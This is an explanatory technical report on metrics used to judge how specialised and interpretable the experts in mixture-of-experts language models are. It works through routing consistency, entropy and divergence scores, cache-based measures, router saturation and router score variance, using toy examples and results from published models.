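# Interpretability metrics for experts in sparse models: what routing consistency, score variance and output similarity measure

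## How a sparse model chooses experts, and what "specialised" could mean

A language model reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. In a conventional, or dense, model, each layer has one feed-forward network that every token goes through. A mixture-of-experts model, a design now common in large language models, replaces that network in some layers with many small ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them to run for each token. The main reason for the design is that the model can hold many more parameters than it uses for any one token, which saves computation.

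Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, built language and translation models around a layer of this kind with up to thousands of experts. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, on each token.

Researchers have proposed several metrics for how specialised or interpretable an expert is. Interpreting these metrics requires knowing what the layer computes and which sense of "specialised" each metric relates to.

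### From hidden state to output

When a token reaches the layer, the model represents it as a list of numbers called the hidden state, which carries information about the token and its context. In the larger DeepSeek-V4 model the list has 7,168 entries. The router is usually a single matrix with one row of learned weights for each expert. It multiplies each row by the hidden state, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get that expert's raw score. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. Under top-k routing, only the k experts with the highest scores run. Each takes the same hidden state and returns a vector of the same length. The layer multiplies each vector by its expert's probability and adds the results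 together.

Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, the paper on a small model with public weights, code and training data, put the whole layer in one line. With x for the hidden state, W for the router matrix and Eᵢ for the i-th expert, it reads:

p = softmax(Wx),  y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the k experts with the largest pᵢ

OLMoE has 64 experts per layer and k = 8. A toy layer with four experts, k = 2 and a two-number hidden state, x = (2, 1), is enough to show the arithmetic.

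| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router weights | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Raw score | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Probability | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 |
| Runs? | yes | yes | no | no |

Suppose that expert 1 returns (1, 3) for this token and expert 2 returns (2, −1). The layer's output is 0.644 × (1, 3) + 0.237 × (2, −1), or about (1.12, 1.69), which the model adds to the hidden state before the next layer. The model doesn't run experts 3 and 4 for this token, so they add nothing to the output and require no computation.

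Models differ in the last step. *MaskCoFT* (2026), a paper on running sparse models with little memory, contrasts DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which uses the probabilities unchanged, with Mixtral, which rescales those of the chosen experts so that they add up to one. In the toy layer the rescaled weights are 0.731 and 0.269. The models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) apply softmax to the selected experts only, which gives the same weights. Other models don't use softmax. DeepSeek-V3 passes each raw score separately through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The four toy scores become 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, which do not add up to one. The "router score" for expert 1 on this one token could therefore be 2, 0.644, 0.731 or 0.88, depending on the model and the stage at which the score is taken, so any metric built on router scores depends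 on which of these it uses.

### Load balancing and shared experts

Without some corrective, the router tends to keep choosing the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues explain that an expert that gets more tokens early on learns faster, so the router sends it even more. They trained six copies of a 256-expert model with different strengths of two balancing penalties. With both penalties off, the busiest expert carried 17.8 times the average load, and the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was 39.8. In the other five runs, the busiest expert carried at most 1.47 times the average load and perplexity was between 35.6 and 35.7, so the strength of the penalties hardly affected quality in that experiment as long as at least one was on.

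Such correctives are called load balancing. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, give two reasons for it: rarely used experts do not get enough training, and when experts sit on different processors, an overloaded one holds up the rest. For each expert, they multiply its share of tokens (scaled so that an equal share counts as 1) by its average router probability. The penalty is the sum of these products. In the toy layer, perfectly even use gives 4 × (1 × 0.25) = 1. If every token looked like the one above, experts 1 and 2 would each have a scaled share of 2 and the others 0, and the sum would be 2 × 0.644 + 2 × 0.237 = 1.76. Training adds a small multiple of this number to the main loss. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) warns that too small a multiple has no effect and too large a one pulls the model away from its actual task.

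A newer method adjusts the selection directly. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V3's version, in which the router adds a bias to each expert's score when picking the top k but leaves it out when weighting the outputs. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives an update rule that raises the bias by a fixed step when an expert has received fewer tokens than average and lowers it when the expert has received more. In the earlier example with four sigmoid scores, a bias of 0.3 raises expert 3's score from 0.50 to 0.80, above expert 2's 0.73. Experts 1 and 3 then run, although the router's own score was higher for expert 2 than for expert 3.

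Load balancing makes routing harder to interpret. In a well-balanced layer, each of the N experts receives close to 1/N of the selections, so we can learn almost nothing about an expert from how many tokens it receives. Some tokens also go to an expert because it had received too few.

Some sparse models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. Dai and colleagues argued that all tokens need some common knowledge, and that if every expert is optional, several will learn the same common material. They therefore made one or more experts shared, hoping that the remaining "routed" experts would concentrate on what is distinctive. They also split the experts into smaller ones and ran more of them at a time. With 16 experts and k = 2, there are 120 possible pairs, while splitting each expert into four and running eight gives more than 4.4 billion combinations.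 Smaller experts have been adopted more widely than shared ones. DeepSeek-V4's larger model uses both, with 384 routed experts per layer, six of them active, and one shared expert. Muennighoff and colleagues tried a shared expert, found it ineffective, and left it out.

### Four questions behind one word

Dai and colleagues define specialisation as each expert acquiring "non-overlapping and focused knowledge". In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) use the name "Specialisation Hypothesis" for the common explanation of why sparse models work, which is that different experts specialise in different parts of the input data or in different types of computation. Either kind of specialisation can occur without the other, and people also use the word in two other senses.

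The easiest thing to observe about an expert is which tokens it receives. In a translation model, Shazeer and colleagues found an expert whose highest-weighted inputs were the article "a" introducing the object in a verb phrase about importance or leadership, such as "plays a central" or "taken a leading". Most later work instead sorts tokens by domain, a category of text such as code or law that the researcher chooses, and compares an expert's intake with a baseline, the value expected by chance. An expert that draws 10% of its tokens from code is unremarkable if code makes up 10% of the text. An expert can also receive a distinctive set of tokens without the router having learned anything. In the first three mixture-of-experts layers of DeepSeek-V4, a hash function fixed before training assigns experts from the token's identity number alone, so each expert receives the same vocabulary items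 every time.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) points out that selection only gives an expert the opportunity to act, and that a selected expert may still return a vector close to zero. One expert may also do different work for different kinds of text. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined the individual neurons inside the experts of six models. These neurons are hidden units, and each expert has hundreds or thousands of them. The study scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, counting both the router's weight and the neuron's own activity, and kept the top 6.25% in every layer for each domain. The neurons kept for two samples from the same domain overlapped by 58 to 74%. For samples from different domains, the overlap was 15 to 24%, compared with the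 roughly 6% that random selection would give.

These domain-related neurons sit in experts that serve several domains. Zhou and colleagues found that an expert with more than its share of a domain's neurons also tends to receive more of that domain's tokens. But the tokens an expert receives are only a rough guide to what it computes, because the median rank correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.67 across the six models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

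In this report, an expert is important only if removing it makes the model's predictions worse. Shazeer and colleagues instead define "importance" as the sum of the router's weights for an expert over a batch of text, which measures how much the expert is used. A heavily used expert may not be important in our sense. Suppose two experts have learned nearly the same function, but one receives most of the Python and the other most of the Java. Both are heavily used, yet deleting either might barely harm predictions if the router sends its tokens to the other. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) reports that the DeepSeek-V3 team took greater sensitivity to the removal of top experts as a sign that a model had less redundancy.

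The last question is whether a person can say in words what the expert is for. An expert is interpretable if a short description lets someone predict when the model uses it or what it does. A specialised expert need not be interpretable, because it could handle a sharply defined set of inputs that corresponds to no human category, or to a dozen unrelated ones. Lasy and colleagues nonetheless describe interpretability as a seeming corollary of the Specialisation Hypothesis, one that earlier studies have struggled to confirm. A unit that responds to one coherent concept is called monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic. Researchers disagree about which term describes experts. Wang and colleagues argue that routing has a simple mechanical explanation in the geometry of hidden states, but that its patterns are still hard for people to interpret.

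### Why sparsity looked promising, and what people measure

In early informal discussions, people worried about the opacity of neural networks hoped that sparse models would be easier to understand. One argument was that several small networks would take less effort to understand than one large one. If the effort grows with the square of the number of units, a single network of 1,000 units takes 1,000,000 steps, while five separate networks of 200 units take 200,000 in total. The other argument was that routing forces a division of labour, so an investigator can make a first guess about what any group of neurons does before looking inside it.

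Sceptics replied that the pieces were still too big, since nobody could fully interpret even small dense models. They added that training optimises only the loss function, which has no term rewarding a division of labour along human lines. Attention layers had also long been split into parallel "heads", and studying them individually had helped only a little. DeepSeek-V4's larger model has 23,424 routed experts, 384 in each of 61 layers. Each is a far smaller part of the whole than the early sceptics had in mind, but still contains 3,072 hidden units.

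A more recent and more technical hope is that sparse routing makes individual neurons easier to interpret. Networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by letting concepts share neurons, a phenomenon called superposition, which makes single neurons hard to read. Herbst and colleagues cite work on toy models in which superposition decreases as routing becomes sparser. Whether this also happens in full-sized models is partly an empirical question, which metrics can help answer.

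Entropy, which recurs in these metrics, measures how evenly a set of shares is spread. It is calculated by multiplying each share by its base-2 logarithm, adding the results and reversing the sign. Four equal shares give 2 bits, a single share of 100% gives 0, and the toy token's router probabilities (0.644, 0.237, 0.087, 0.032) give 1.37. Low entropy in the router probabilities means that the router strongly favours a few experts. The same formula applies to the domains an expert's tokens come from, where low entropy means that most of the tokens come from a few domains.

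Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. To compute it, multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The two toy outputs, (1, 3) and (2, −1), have a cosine of −0.14, so they are close to a right angle. Shrinking the first to (0.001, 0.003) leaves the cosine unchanged, so an expert that adds almost nothing to the hidden state can score as distinct as one that dominates it.

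The metrics fall into three families. Measures of routing consistency describe how regularly the router sends particular tokens to particular experts. Measures of router score variance describe how widely the router's scores spread. Measures of expert output similarity compare the vectors that different experts produce, often by their cosine. Consistency and score variance are calculated without running the experts, so on their own they give evidence about which tokens an expert receives, while output similarity gives evidence about what it computes. Determining whether an expert is important requires an experiment that removes it, and determining whether it is interpretable requires a description that someone can test.

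## Metrics of routing consistency

Metrics of routing consistency use a log of the experts the router picked for each token to measure how often the same picks repeat. Researchers may compare picks across tokens from one domain, occurrences of one word, neighbouring tokens in a passage, or the same token at two points in training. These comparisons have different chance levels, and a model can score high on one and low on another.

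### Purity, entropy and the choice of labels

Suppose a layer has four experts and routes each token to one of them. A researcher feeds it 100 tokens each of code, law, recipes and news, and each expert receives 100 of the 400 tokens.

| Expert | Code | Law | Recipes | News | Purity | Entropy (bits) | Purity if law and news share a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 0.70 |
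| B | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 3 | 45 | 7 | 45 | 0.45 | 1.46 | 0.90 |
| D | 2 | 20 | 58 | 20 | 0.58 | 1.50 | 0.58 |

Purity is the largest share of an expert's tokens that comes from any one domain. Entropy uses all four shares and is lower when the tokens are concentrated in fewer domains. Both metrics rank A first and B last, but they rank C and D differently. D has higher purity because more than half of its tokens are recipes. C has lower entropy because it receives little except law and news. Which of them is "more specialised" depends on whether the term means receiving mostly one domain or receiving little from most domains.

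If the researcher gives law and news a single label, C's purity becomes 0.90, the highest of the four, although the router has sent it the same tokens. B's purity doubles to 0.50 only because the new label covers half the text.

Comparing each expert's tokens with the overall mix of text removes this second problem. With p for a domain's share of the expert's tokens and q for its share of all tokens, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is D = Σ p log₂(p/q), which is zero when the expert's mix of domains matches that of the text. It is 0.64 bits for A, 0 for B, 0.54 for C and 0.50 for D. Merging law and news leaves all four values unchanged, because the text contains equal amounts of the two domains and each expert receives them in equal amounts. Merging code and law instead would cut C's value from 0.54 to 0.22, since C receives plenty of law and hardly any code. Badly chosen domain labels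 can therefore hide specialisation even when the metric has a baseline. Purity is easiest to interpret when researchers train a model on domains they defined themselves.

Muennighoff and colleagues define "domain specialisation" as the share of a domain's tokens that go to a given expert. If a layer sends all 10 tokens of a poem to an expert that also handles 990 tokens of code, the expert's domain specialisation for poetry is 100%, even though poetry makes up only 1% of the tokens it receives.

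They used this measure to compare OLMoE with Mixtral, an earlier model with eight experts per layer and two active. OLMoE activates 8 of 64 experts, so an expert would receive 12.5% of tokens by chance, but one expert in the first layer received nearly every token from scientific papers. General web text was spread much more evenly across experts. In Mixtral, every expert stayed close to chance, which is 25%, in all the layers and domains examined. The Mixtral result fitted the view at the time. In *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) list the 2024 Mixtral paper among several studies that found no coherent routing by topic.

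Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Mixtral's developers made its experts from a single dense model, which would have given them all the same starting point. But *ReMoE* (2024) also reports even routing across topics for most experts in a small eight-expert model with ordinary top-k routing. A matching model whose router lets the number of active experts vary sent more than half of the tokens from three technical domains to one expert in a middle layer. Some models, including Mixtral, lack topic patterns in their routing, but later ones with more experts or other routers have them.

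### A score for each domain

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DBES*, a benchmark for expert specialisation, apply KL divergence in the other direction. They take one domain at a time and ask how unevenly its tokens fall across the experts:

S = (1/L) Σ over layers Σ over experts P log(P × E)

Here P is an expert's share of the domain's selections, E is the number of experts per layer and L is the number of layers. In the four-expert example, S is 0.88 bits for code, 0.44 for recipes and 0.19 each for law and news.

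Across nine text collections, three versions of Qwen3 scored between 0.43 and 1.09, GLM-4.6 between 0.15 and 0.47, and DeepSeek-R1 between 0.10 and 0.31. Under top-k routing, no expert can receive more than 1/k of the selections, so S cannot exceed log(E/k). That limit is 4 bits for the smaller Qwen3 model, which runs 8 of 128 experts, and 5 bits for DeepSeek-R1, which runs 8 of 256, so the number of experts does not explain the gap in scores.

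The formula compares routing with equal use of all experts, so a high value does not necessarily mean that the router treats domains differently. If expert A received 70% of the tokens from every domain and the other experts 10% each, S would be 0.64 bits for all four domains. Wang, Lu and colleagues therefore add "domain isolation", which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between one domain's routing shares and those of each other domain. In this example it would be 0. The Qwen3 models scored 0.37 to 0.64 on it and DeepSeek-R1 0.22 to 0.40, so routing does differ more between domains in the Qwen3 models. The paper describes DeepSeek-R1's low values as a strategy of distributed collaboration between experts. Stricter load balancing during training would also lower S, and S alone does not show which explanation is correct.

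Domain isolation also depends on the list of domains. Two of the nine collections are medical, and their scores are nearly identical throughout. If their routing is also nearly identical, each lowers the other's isolation score. In that case, dropping one would raise the medical score of the largest Qwen3 model from 0.58 to about 0.66.

### The "standing committee"

A router that sends every domain to the same few experts would have high S and no isolation. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that sparse models do roughly this. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, into nine domains. For each domain, they averaged the router's probabilities over the questions and listed the k experts with the highest averages. They then compared the lists for every pair of domains using the Jaccard index, which is the number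 of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

| Model | Experts, active | Mean Jaccard index | Gini coefficient | Gini if the same k experts always ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64, 8 | 0.874 | 0.896 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64, 6 | 0.867 | 0.921 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128, 8 | 0.867 | 0.947 | 0.938 |

In OLMoE, an index of 0.874 means that two domains share about seven and a half of their eight leading experts, whereas random lists would share one. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when all experts have equal weight to nearly 1 when a single expert has all the weight. The last column gives the coefficient for a hypothetical router that uses the same k experts with equal weights on every question, and the measured values are slightly higher.

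Wang, Xu and colleagues selected a "standing committee" from each layer's leading experts. A candidate had to be in the top k for more than 80% of the domains, and they kept the candidates with the best combinations of high average rank and low variation in rank. The committees had one to five members and received up to 70.5% of the router's weight, a maximum reached by four experts in a layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Four experts that always ran would receive 67% if the six active experts shared the weight equally, so the 70.5% mostly reflects that the four were nearly always selected.

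Such concentration is hard to reconcile with load balancing, and with the even spread that Muennighoff and colleagues saw when they routed ordinary web text through OLMoE. The most likely explanation is that Wang, Xu and colleagues measured routing, by default, at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end in the same few words whatever the subject. If these did, routing was measured at nearly the same token in nearly the same position for all nine domains, and the committee may consist of the experts for that token. *DBES* instead counted every generated token, and found substantial isolation between domains in two other versions of Qwen3-30B.

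Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 samples of web text in ten languages. They again found small committees that received 12% to 66% of the weight, but the members were mostly different. Of the 14 layers reported for both datasets, eight have exactly one expert in both committees and six have none. Eight matches would rarely occur by chance among lists this short, so a few experts do seem to be heavily used on very different inputs, though most committee members are not.

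In a further test, they suppressed one layer's committee at a time in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12% for the three layers they highlight. They did not systematically compare this with suppressing other equally busy experts, so the drop shows that the committees matter for these questions, but not that they matter more than any other heavily used group.

### Categories from the model's own vocabulary

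The metrics so far depend on domains that a person chose, but Herbst and colleagues took their categories from the model. A language model stores a vector for each item in its vocabulary and uses that vector to score the item as the next token. They grouped these vectors with the k-means algorithm, using 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 clusters in separate runs. The finest clusters include one for bees and honey and one for ghosts, wizards and vampires.

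With P for an expert's distribution over the clusters and Q for the average distribution of all experts in the layer, their specialisation score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

D is the KL divergence described earlier. The score compares both distributions with their midpoint, so it ranges from 0, for an expert that matches the layer average, to 1, for an expert that shares no clusters with it. In the four-expert example, expert A scores 0.15, expert B 0, expert C 0.15 and expert D 0.14. Experts A and C have the same score here, although A had a much higher KL divergence. Q gives every expert the same weight, regardless of how many tokens it handles.

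An expert that receives few tokens will differ from the average by chance. Herbst and colleagues therefore simulate a random expert that draws the same number of tokens from Q, and subtract its expected score. For n tokens and K clusters, this baseline is roughly (K − 1)/(5.5n) when n is large. It is about 0.005 for 100 tokens and four clusters, and about 0.007 for 125,000 tokens and 5,000 clusters. An OLMoE expert receives 125,000 tokens on average when a million pass through the layer.

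They computed the score twice for each expert. The routing version uses the tokens that the expert receives. The functional version uses the tokens that its output makes more likely to come next, found by multiplying the output by the vocabulary vectors. Three of their OLMoE experts show how far the two can differ:

| What the expert appears to do | Routing score, 10 clusters | Routing score, 5,000 | Functional score, 10 clusters | Functional score, 5,000 |
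|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes brackets in LaTeX formulas | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Continues text about role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Handles fragments of Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

In late layers, the functional scores were far higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues conclude that late experts perform narrow tasks, because an expert specialized in a broad domain would score high even with 10 clusters.

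The rise alone is not enough to support the conclusion, because merging categories can never increase a Jensen–Shannon divergence. If each of the 10 clusters were an exact union of some of the 5,000, every expert's raw score would be at least as high on the fine clusters as on the coarse ones. K-means does not produce nested clusters, so scores can fall slightly. The names expert's routing score drops from 0.186 at 1,000 clusters to 0.176 at 5,000. The random-expert baseline also grows with the number of clusters, which may account for part of that drop.

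The size of the rise gives some information. If an expert took everything in a few broad clusters and had no preference within them, its score would not rise at all, which is why merging law and news changed nothing in the four-expert example. A jump from 0.049 to 0.349 therefore means that the expert is selective within the broad clusters. The expert could still specialize in a broad domain, because the broad clusters are not domains. One of the 10 contains word stems such as "analys" and "correl", and one of the 50 contains three-digit numbers. A biology expert would draw on many such clusters and could score low at 10 clusters for that reason alone.

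The role-playing expert, for example, has a low routing score because most of its tokens are common words such as "and" and "of", yet it receives them in discussions of games. A metric based on token identity cannot detect that the context is always the same. Comparing layers at a fixed number of clusters avoids the problem with merging, and in that comparison the functional scores do rise steeply towards the end of OLMoE. Herbst and colleagues caution that the method for reading an expert's output is unreliable in early layers, so the rise is more trustworthy from the middle of the network onwards.

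### Words, parts of speech and meanings

In models where topic is a weak guide to routing, the word itself may be a better one. Muennighoff and colleagues define "vocabulary specialisation" as the share of a vocabulary item's occurrences that go to a given expert. They measured it using the top-scoring expert for each token in layer 7 of OLMoE (the eighth of 16 layers), where the share expected by chance is 1/64. One expert received every occurrence of "Sunday", "Thursday" and "Christmas" in the sample, and another received 92% of those of "Iran". They excluded items that appeared fewer than ten times, but ten occurrences is still a small sample for a figure of 100%. Average vocabulary specialisation was higher in later layers, where routing was also more closely related to the token the model was about to predict than to the one it had just read.

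In DeepSeek-V4's hash-routed layers, vocabulary specialisation is 100% by construction.

*Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) uses the same name for a different quantity, the entropy of an expert's distribution over the vocabulary, scaled to a maximum of 1. Under this definition, lower values mean more specialisation. The average was 0.366 for an ordinary linear router and 0.330 for a router that picks experts by cosine similarity.

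Both papers also measure co-activation, how often two experts run for the same token. Muennighoff and colleagues divide the number of tokens that activate both experts by the number that activate the first. Most pairs in OLMoE had low values, but two experts that both handle connecting words such as "Then" and "Therefore" reached 60%. Only differences between pairs are informative, because the number of experts active per token fixes the average. Whenever an OLMoE expert runs, seven of the other 63 run too, so its average co-activation is 7/63, or 11%, under any routing pattern. In the cosine-similarity paper, each token activates four of 256 experts, and therefore 6 of 32,640 possible pairs. The average over pairs is 0.00018 whatever the router does, yet the paper takes its average of about 0.0002 as a sign that its experts are selected independently.

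Routing may also depend on grammar. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, ran 5,000 English sentences through six models. For each part of speech in each layer, they calculated the share of tokens that went to the k most-used experts. Averaged over layers and 13 parts of speech, the share was 50% in Mixtral, compared with 25% under uniform routing, and 49% in OLMoE, compared with 12.5%. Mixtral's routing is therefore far from random, even though it barely varies with topic.

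The uniform baseline makes these results look somewhat stronger than they are, because an expert that receives many tokens of all kinds counts towards every part of speech. A second analysis removed this effect by comparing each expert's mix of parts of speech with that of the whole sample. The average KL divergence ranged from 0.21 to 0.73 across the six models. Antoine and colleagues note that it is hard to say what counts as a large value, because KL divergence has no upper limit.

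They also trained a small neural network to predict a token's part of speech from the list of experts it visited in every layer. The network was right 75% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Choosing each word's most common part of speech was right 91% of the time. Routing therefore carries much grammatical information, but no more than the word itself does. The result is consistent with routers responding to grammar and with routers responding to particular words.

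To separate a word from its meaning, Olson and colleagues used about 1,000 sentence pairs from a test called Words-in-Context. Each pair contains the same word, in the same sense or in two different senses: people carry camping gear, but sound also carries over water. They asked six models to define the word in its context and recorded the routing at the word in the reply. If o of the k active experts are the same for both sentences, out of N in the layer, their overlap score is:

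score = (o/k − k/N) / (1 − k/N)

Chance-corrected overlap is 0 when two selections share as many experts as expected by chance, and 1 when they are identical. DeepSeek-R1 runs 8 of 256 experts, so two selections that share five have an overlap of 5/8, or 0.625, and the overlap expected by chance is 8/256, or 0.031. The corrected score is (0.625 − 0.031)/(1 − 0.031), or 0.61.

In all six models, overlap was higher when the word had the same sense, with p < 0.001 on average across layers. A second test kept the sentence and changed the word. In all six models, replacing "glorious" with "splendid" preserved more of the routing than replacing it with "notable". The gaps were widest in the middle layers.

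These results show that meaning influences routing, since the word in the first test was identical in both sentences. The influence is small, with average differences of around 0.06 or less. In DeepSeek-R1, 0.06 is less than half an expert out of eight. Most of the overlap was present whether or not the meanings matched. The same calculation can compare any two inputs, such as two solutions to one maths question, but the overlap score means little without a similar comparison, because experts that run for nearly every input raise the score for every pair.

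### Neighbouring tokens

Routing consistency, the degree to which a router keeps choosing the same experts throughout a passage, matters on phones and small computers because only some experts fit into fast memory and fetching the others takes time. *Not All Models Suit Expert Offloading* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two metrics for it.

Segment routing best performance (SRP) asks how well someone could predict an expert's activity if the prediction had to stay the same for a whole segment of m tokens. The quality of the prediction is its F1 score:

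F1 = 2 × (active tokens predicted correctly) / (tokens predicted active + tokens actually active)

SRP is the highest F1 that any such prediction can reach. For example, suppose an expert runs for eight of 16 tokens, which are split into four segments of four. If those eight tokens fill two segments, predicting "active" for those two gives an F1 of 2 × 8/(8 + 8), or 1. If two fall in each segment, the best choice is to predict "active" for all four, which gives 2 × 8/(16 + 8), or 0.67. The real metric uses segments that start at every token and pools all the experts in a layer or model.

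Segment cache best hit rate (SCH) directly simulates a cache that holds a fixed number of experts and, when it needs space, drops those that the next m tokens will use least. SCH is the share of requests for which the expert is already in the cache. If the router selects experts A, A, B, A, C, A and the cache starts empty with room for two, it loads A, B and C once each, and the hit rate is 3/6.

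Liang and colleagues measured 20 models on 22,528 samples of 512 tokens, from sources such as books, code and chat. The models had similar SRPs for segments of four tokens, but the differences widened as the segments grew. GRIN-MoE and Jamba-Mini are similar in size and have the same number of experts, with one in eight active. On the same Java code, a layer of GRIN-MoE used certain experts continuously, while a layer of Jamba-Mini switched experts much more often. Over the whole corpus, with segments of 16 tokens (m = 16), GRIN-MoE had an SRP of 0.50 and Jamba-Mini 0.38.

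Comparisons between models with different proportions of active experts need more care. Predicting that every expert is always active gives an F1 of 2r/(1 + r), where r is the proportion of experts active for each token, so no model's SRP can be lower.

| Model | Proportion active (r) | Lowest possible SRP | Measured SRP, m = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1/16 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| GRIN-MoE | 1/8 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
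| Mixtral-8x7B | 1/4 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Jamba-Mini | 1/8 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 3/32 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Mixtral's raw SRP is close to GRIN-MoE's, but it is only 0.09 above Mixtral's minimum. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has a lower SRP than Mixtral, but it is 0.21 above its own minimum. To avoid relying on raw SRP alone, Liang and colleagues also report the ratio of the number of experts activated by the best segment-level prediction to the number that actually run. For long segments, this ratio is about 1.25 in the group of models that includes Qwen3 and GRIN-MoE, and about 2.5 in Mixtral's group.

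They then trained a series of small models that differed in one design choice at a time. Shared experts lowered local consistency. So did strong local load balancing, because an expert that handles an entire passage is overused within it. Load balancing over the whole corpus was compatible with high consistency, because different passages can use different experts. In the 20 existing models, experts specialized in certain domains contributed more to local consistency than experts specialized in certain words. This makes sense because a topic lasts for many tokens and a word for one or two. High SRP is indirect evidence that routing follows something that persists through a passage, but the metric does not identify what. For most models, a cache about twice the size of the active set gave the best balance between hit rate and memory.

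*DBES* has a simpler measure, "n-gram expertise", which is the share of runs of n tokens in which at least one expert stays active throughout. Raw values for the smaller Qwen3 model and DeepSeek-R1 are not comparable because their chance levels differ. Two random selections share at least one expert 41% of the time in the Qwen3 model, which selects 8 of 128 experts, and 23% of the time in DeepSeek-R1, which selects 8 of 256.

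### Training checkpoints

The remaining kind of repetition, which Muennighoff and colleagues call "router saturation", concerns the same token at different stages of training. For each token, they count how many of the k experts selected at an intermediate checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) are also selected at the end of training, divide by k, and average over all tokens. If a token goes to experts 1 and 2 at the checkpoint and to experts 1 and 3 in the finished model, it contributes 0.5. Random selection would give k/N on average, where N is the total number of experts. For OLMoE, this is 12.5%.

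In OLMoE, saturation had reached about 60% in some layers after 1% of training, and about 80% after 40% of training. Correcting for chance with the formula from the Words-in-Context test gives 0.54 and 0.77. Later layers settled sooner, and the first layer was much slower than the rest. The highest-scoring expert for each token also took longer to settle than the set of eight experts.

Early saturation means that the division of tokens among experts is largely in place before the model has learned most of what it will learn, but it doesn't show that the division is meaningful. A router frozen at its random starting values could have nearly 100% saturation if the hidden states changed little, and hash routing has exactly 100%.

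*Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* says it follows OLMoE's framework, but it defines "router saturation" differently, as the entropy of the router's probabilities for a single token divided by the maximum possible entropy. This measure requires only the router's scores from one checkpoint. For the earlier toy token, with an entropy of 1.37 bits out of a possible 2, it is 0.69. The paper reports values from 0.47 to 0.93 across the layers of one model with a linear router. Here, 0.93 means that the router gives nearly equal probability to all its experts, whereas in OLMoE's sense it would mean that the router's choices have almost stopped changing.

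## Metrics of router score variance

Normalised entropy, which *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* calls saturation, belongs to the second family of metrics. These use the router's scores instead of its final choices. In a layer with four experts and one active, tokens with router probabilities of (0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24) and (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) both go to expert 1. A log of the router's choices would record both tokens identically, although the router barely prefers expert 1 for the first and strongly prefers it for the second.

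### Variance across experts and across tokens

Router probabilities form a grid with one row for each token and one column for each expert. Their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, can be computed along a row or down a column.

Variance across experts is calculated from the probabilities the router gives each expert for a single token. If those probabilities are (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the mean is 0.25 and the variance is (0.45² + 3 × 0.15²)/4, or 0.0675. The variance would be zero if all four experts had the same probability. Variance across tokens is calculated from a single expert's probabilities over all tokens, and is zero if the expert gets the same probability for every token. To get one value of each metric for the layer, variance across experts is averaged over tokens, and variance across tokens is averaged over experts.

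The table shows four routers, each scoring four tokens. Whenever one expert has a probability of 0.7, the others have 0.1 each.

| Router's behaviour | Variance across experts | Variance across tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every expert 0.25 for every token | 0 | 0 |
| Gives expert 1 0.7 for every token | 0.0675 | 0 |
| Gives expert 1 0.7 for two tokens, expert 2 for the other two | 0.0675 | 0.045 |
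| Gives a different expert 0.7 for each token | 0.0675 | 0.0675 |

The first two routers differ only in variance across experts, while the second and last differ only in variance across tokens. A router can therefore give some experts much higher scores than others regardless of the token.

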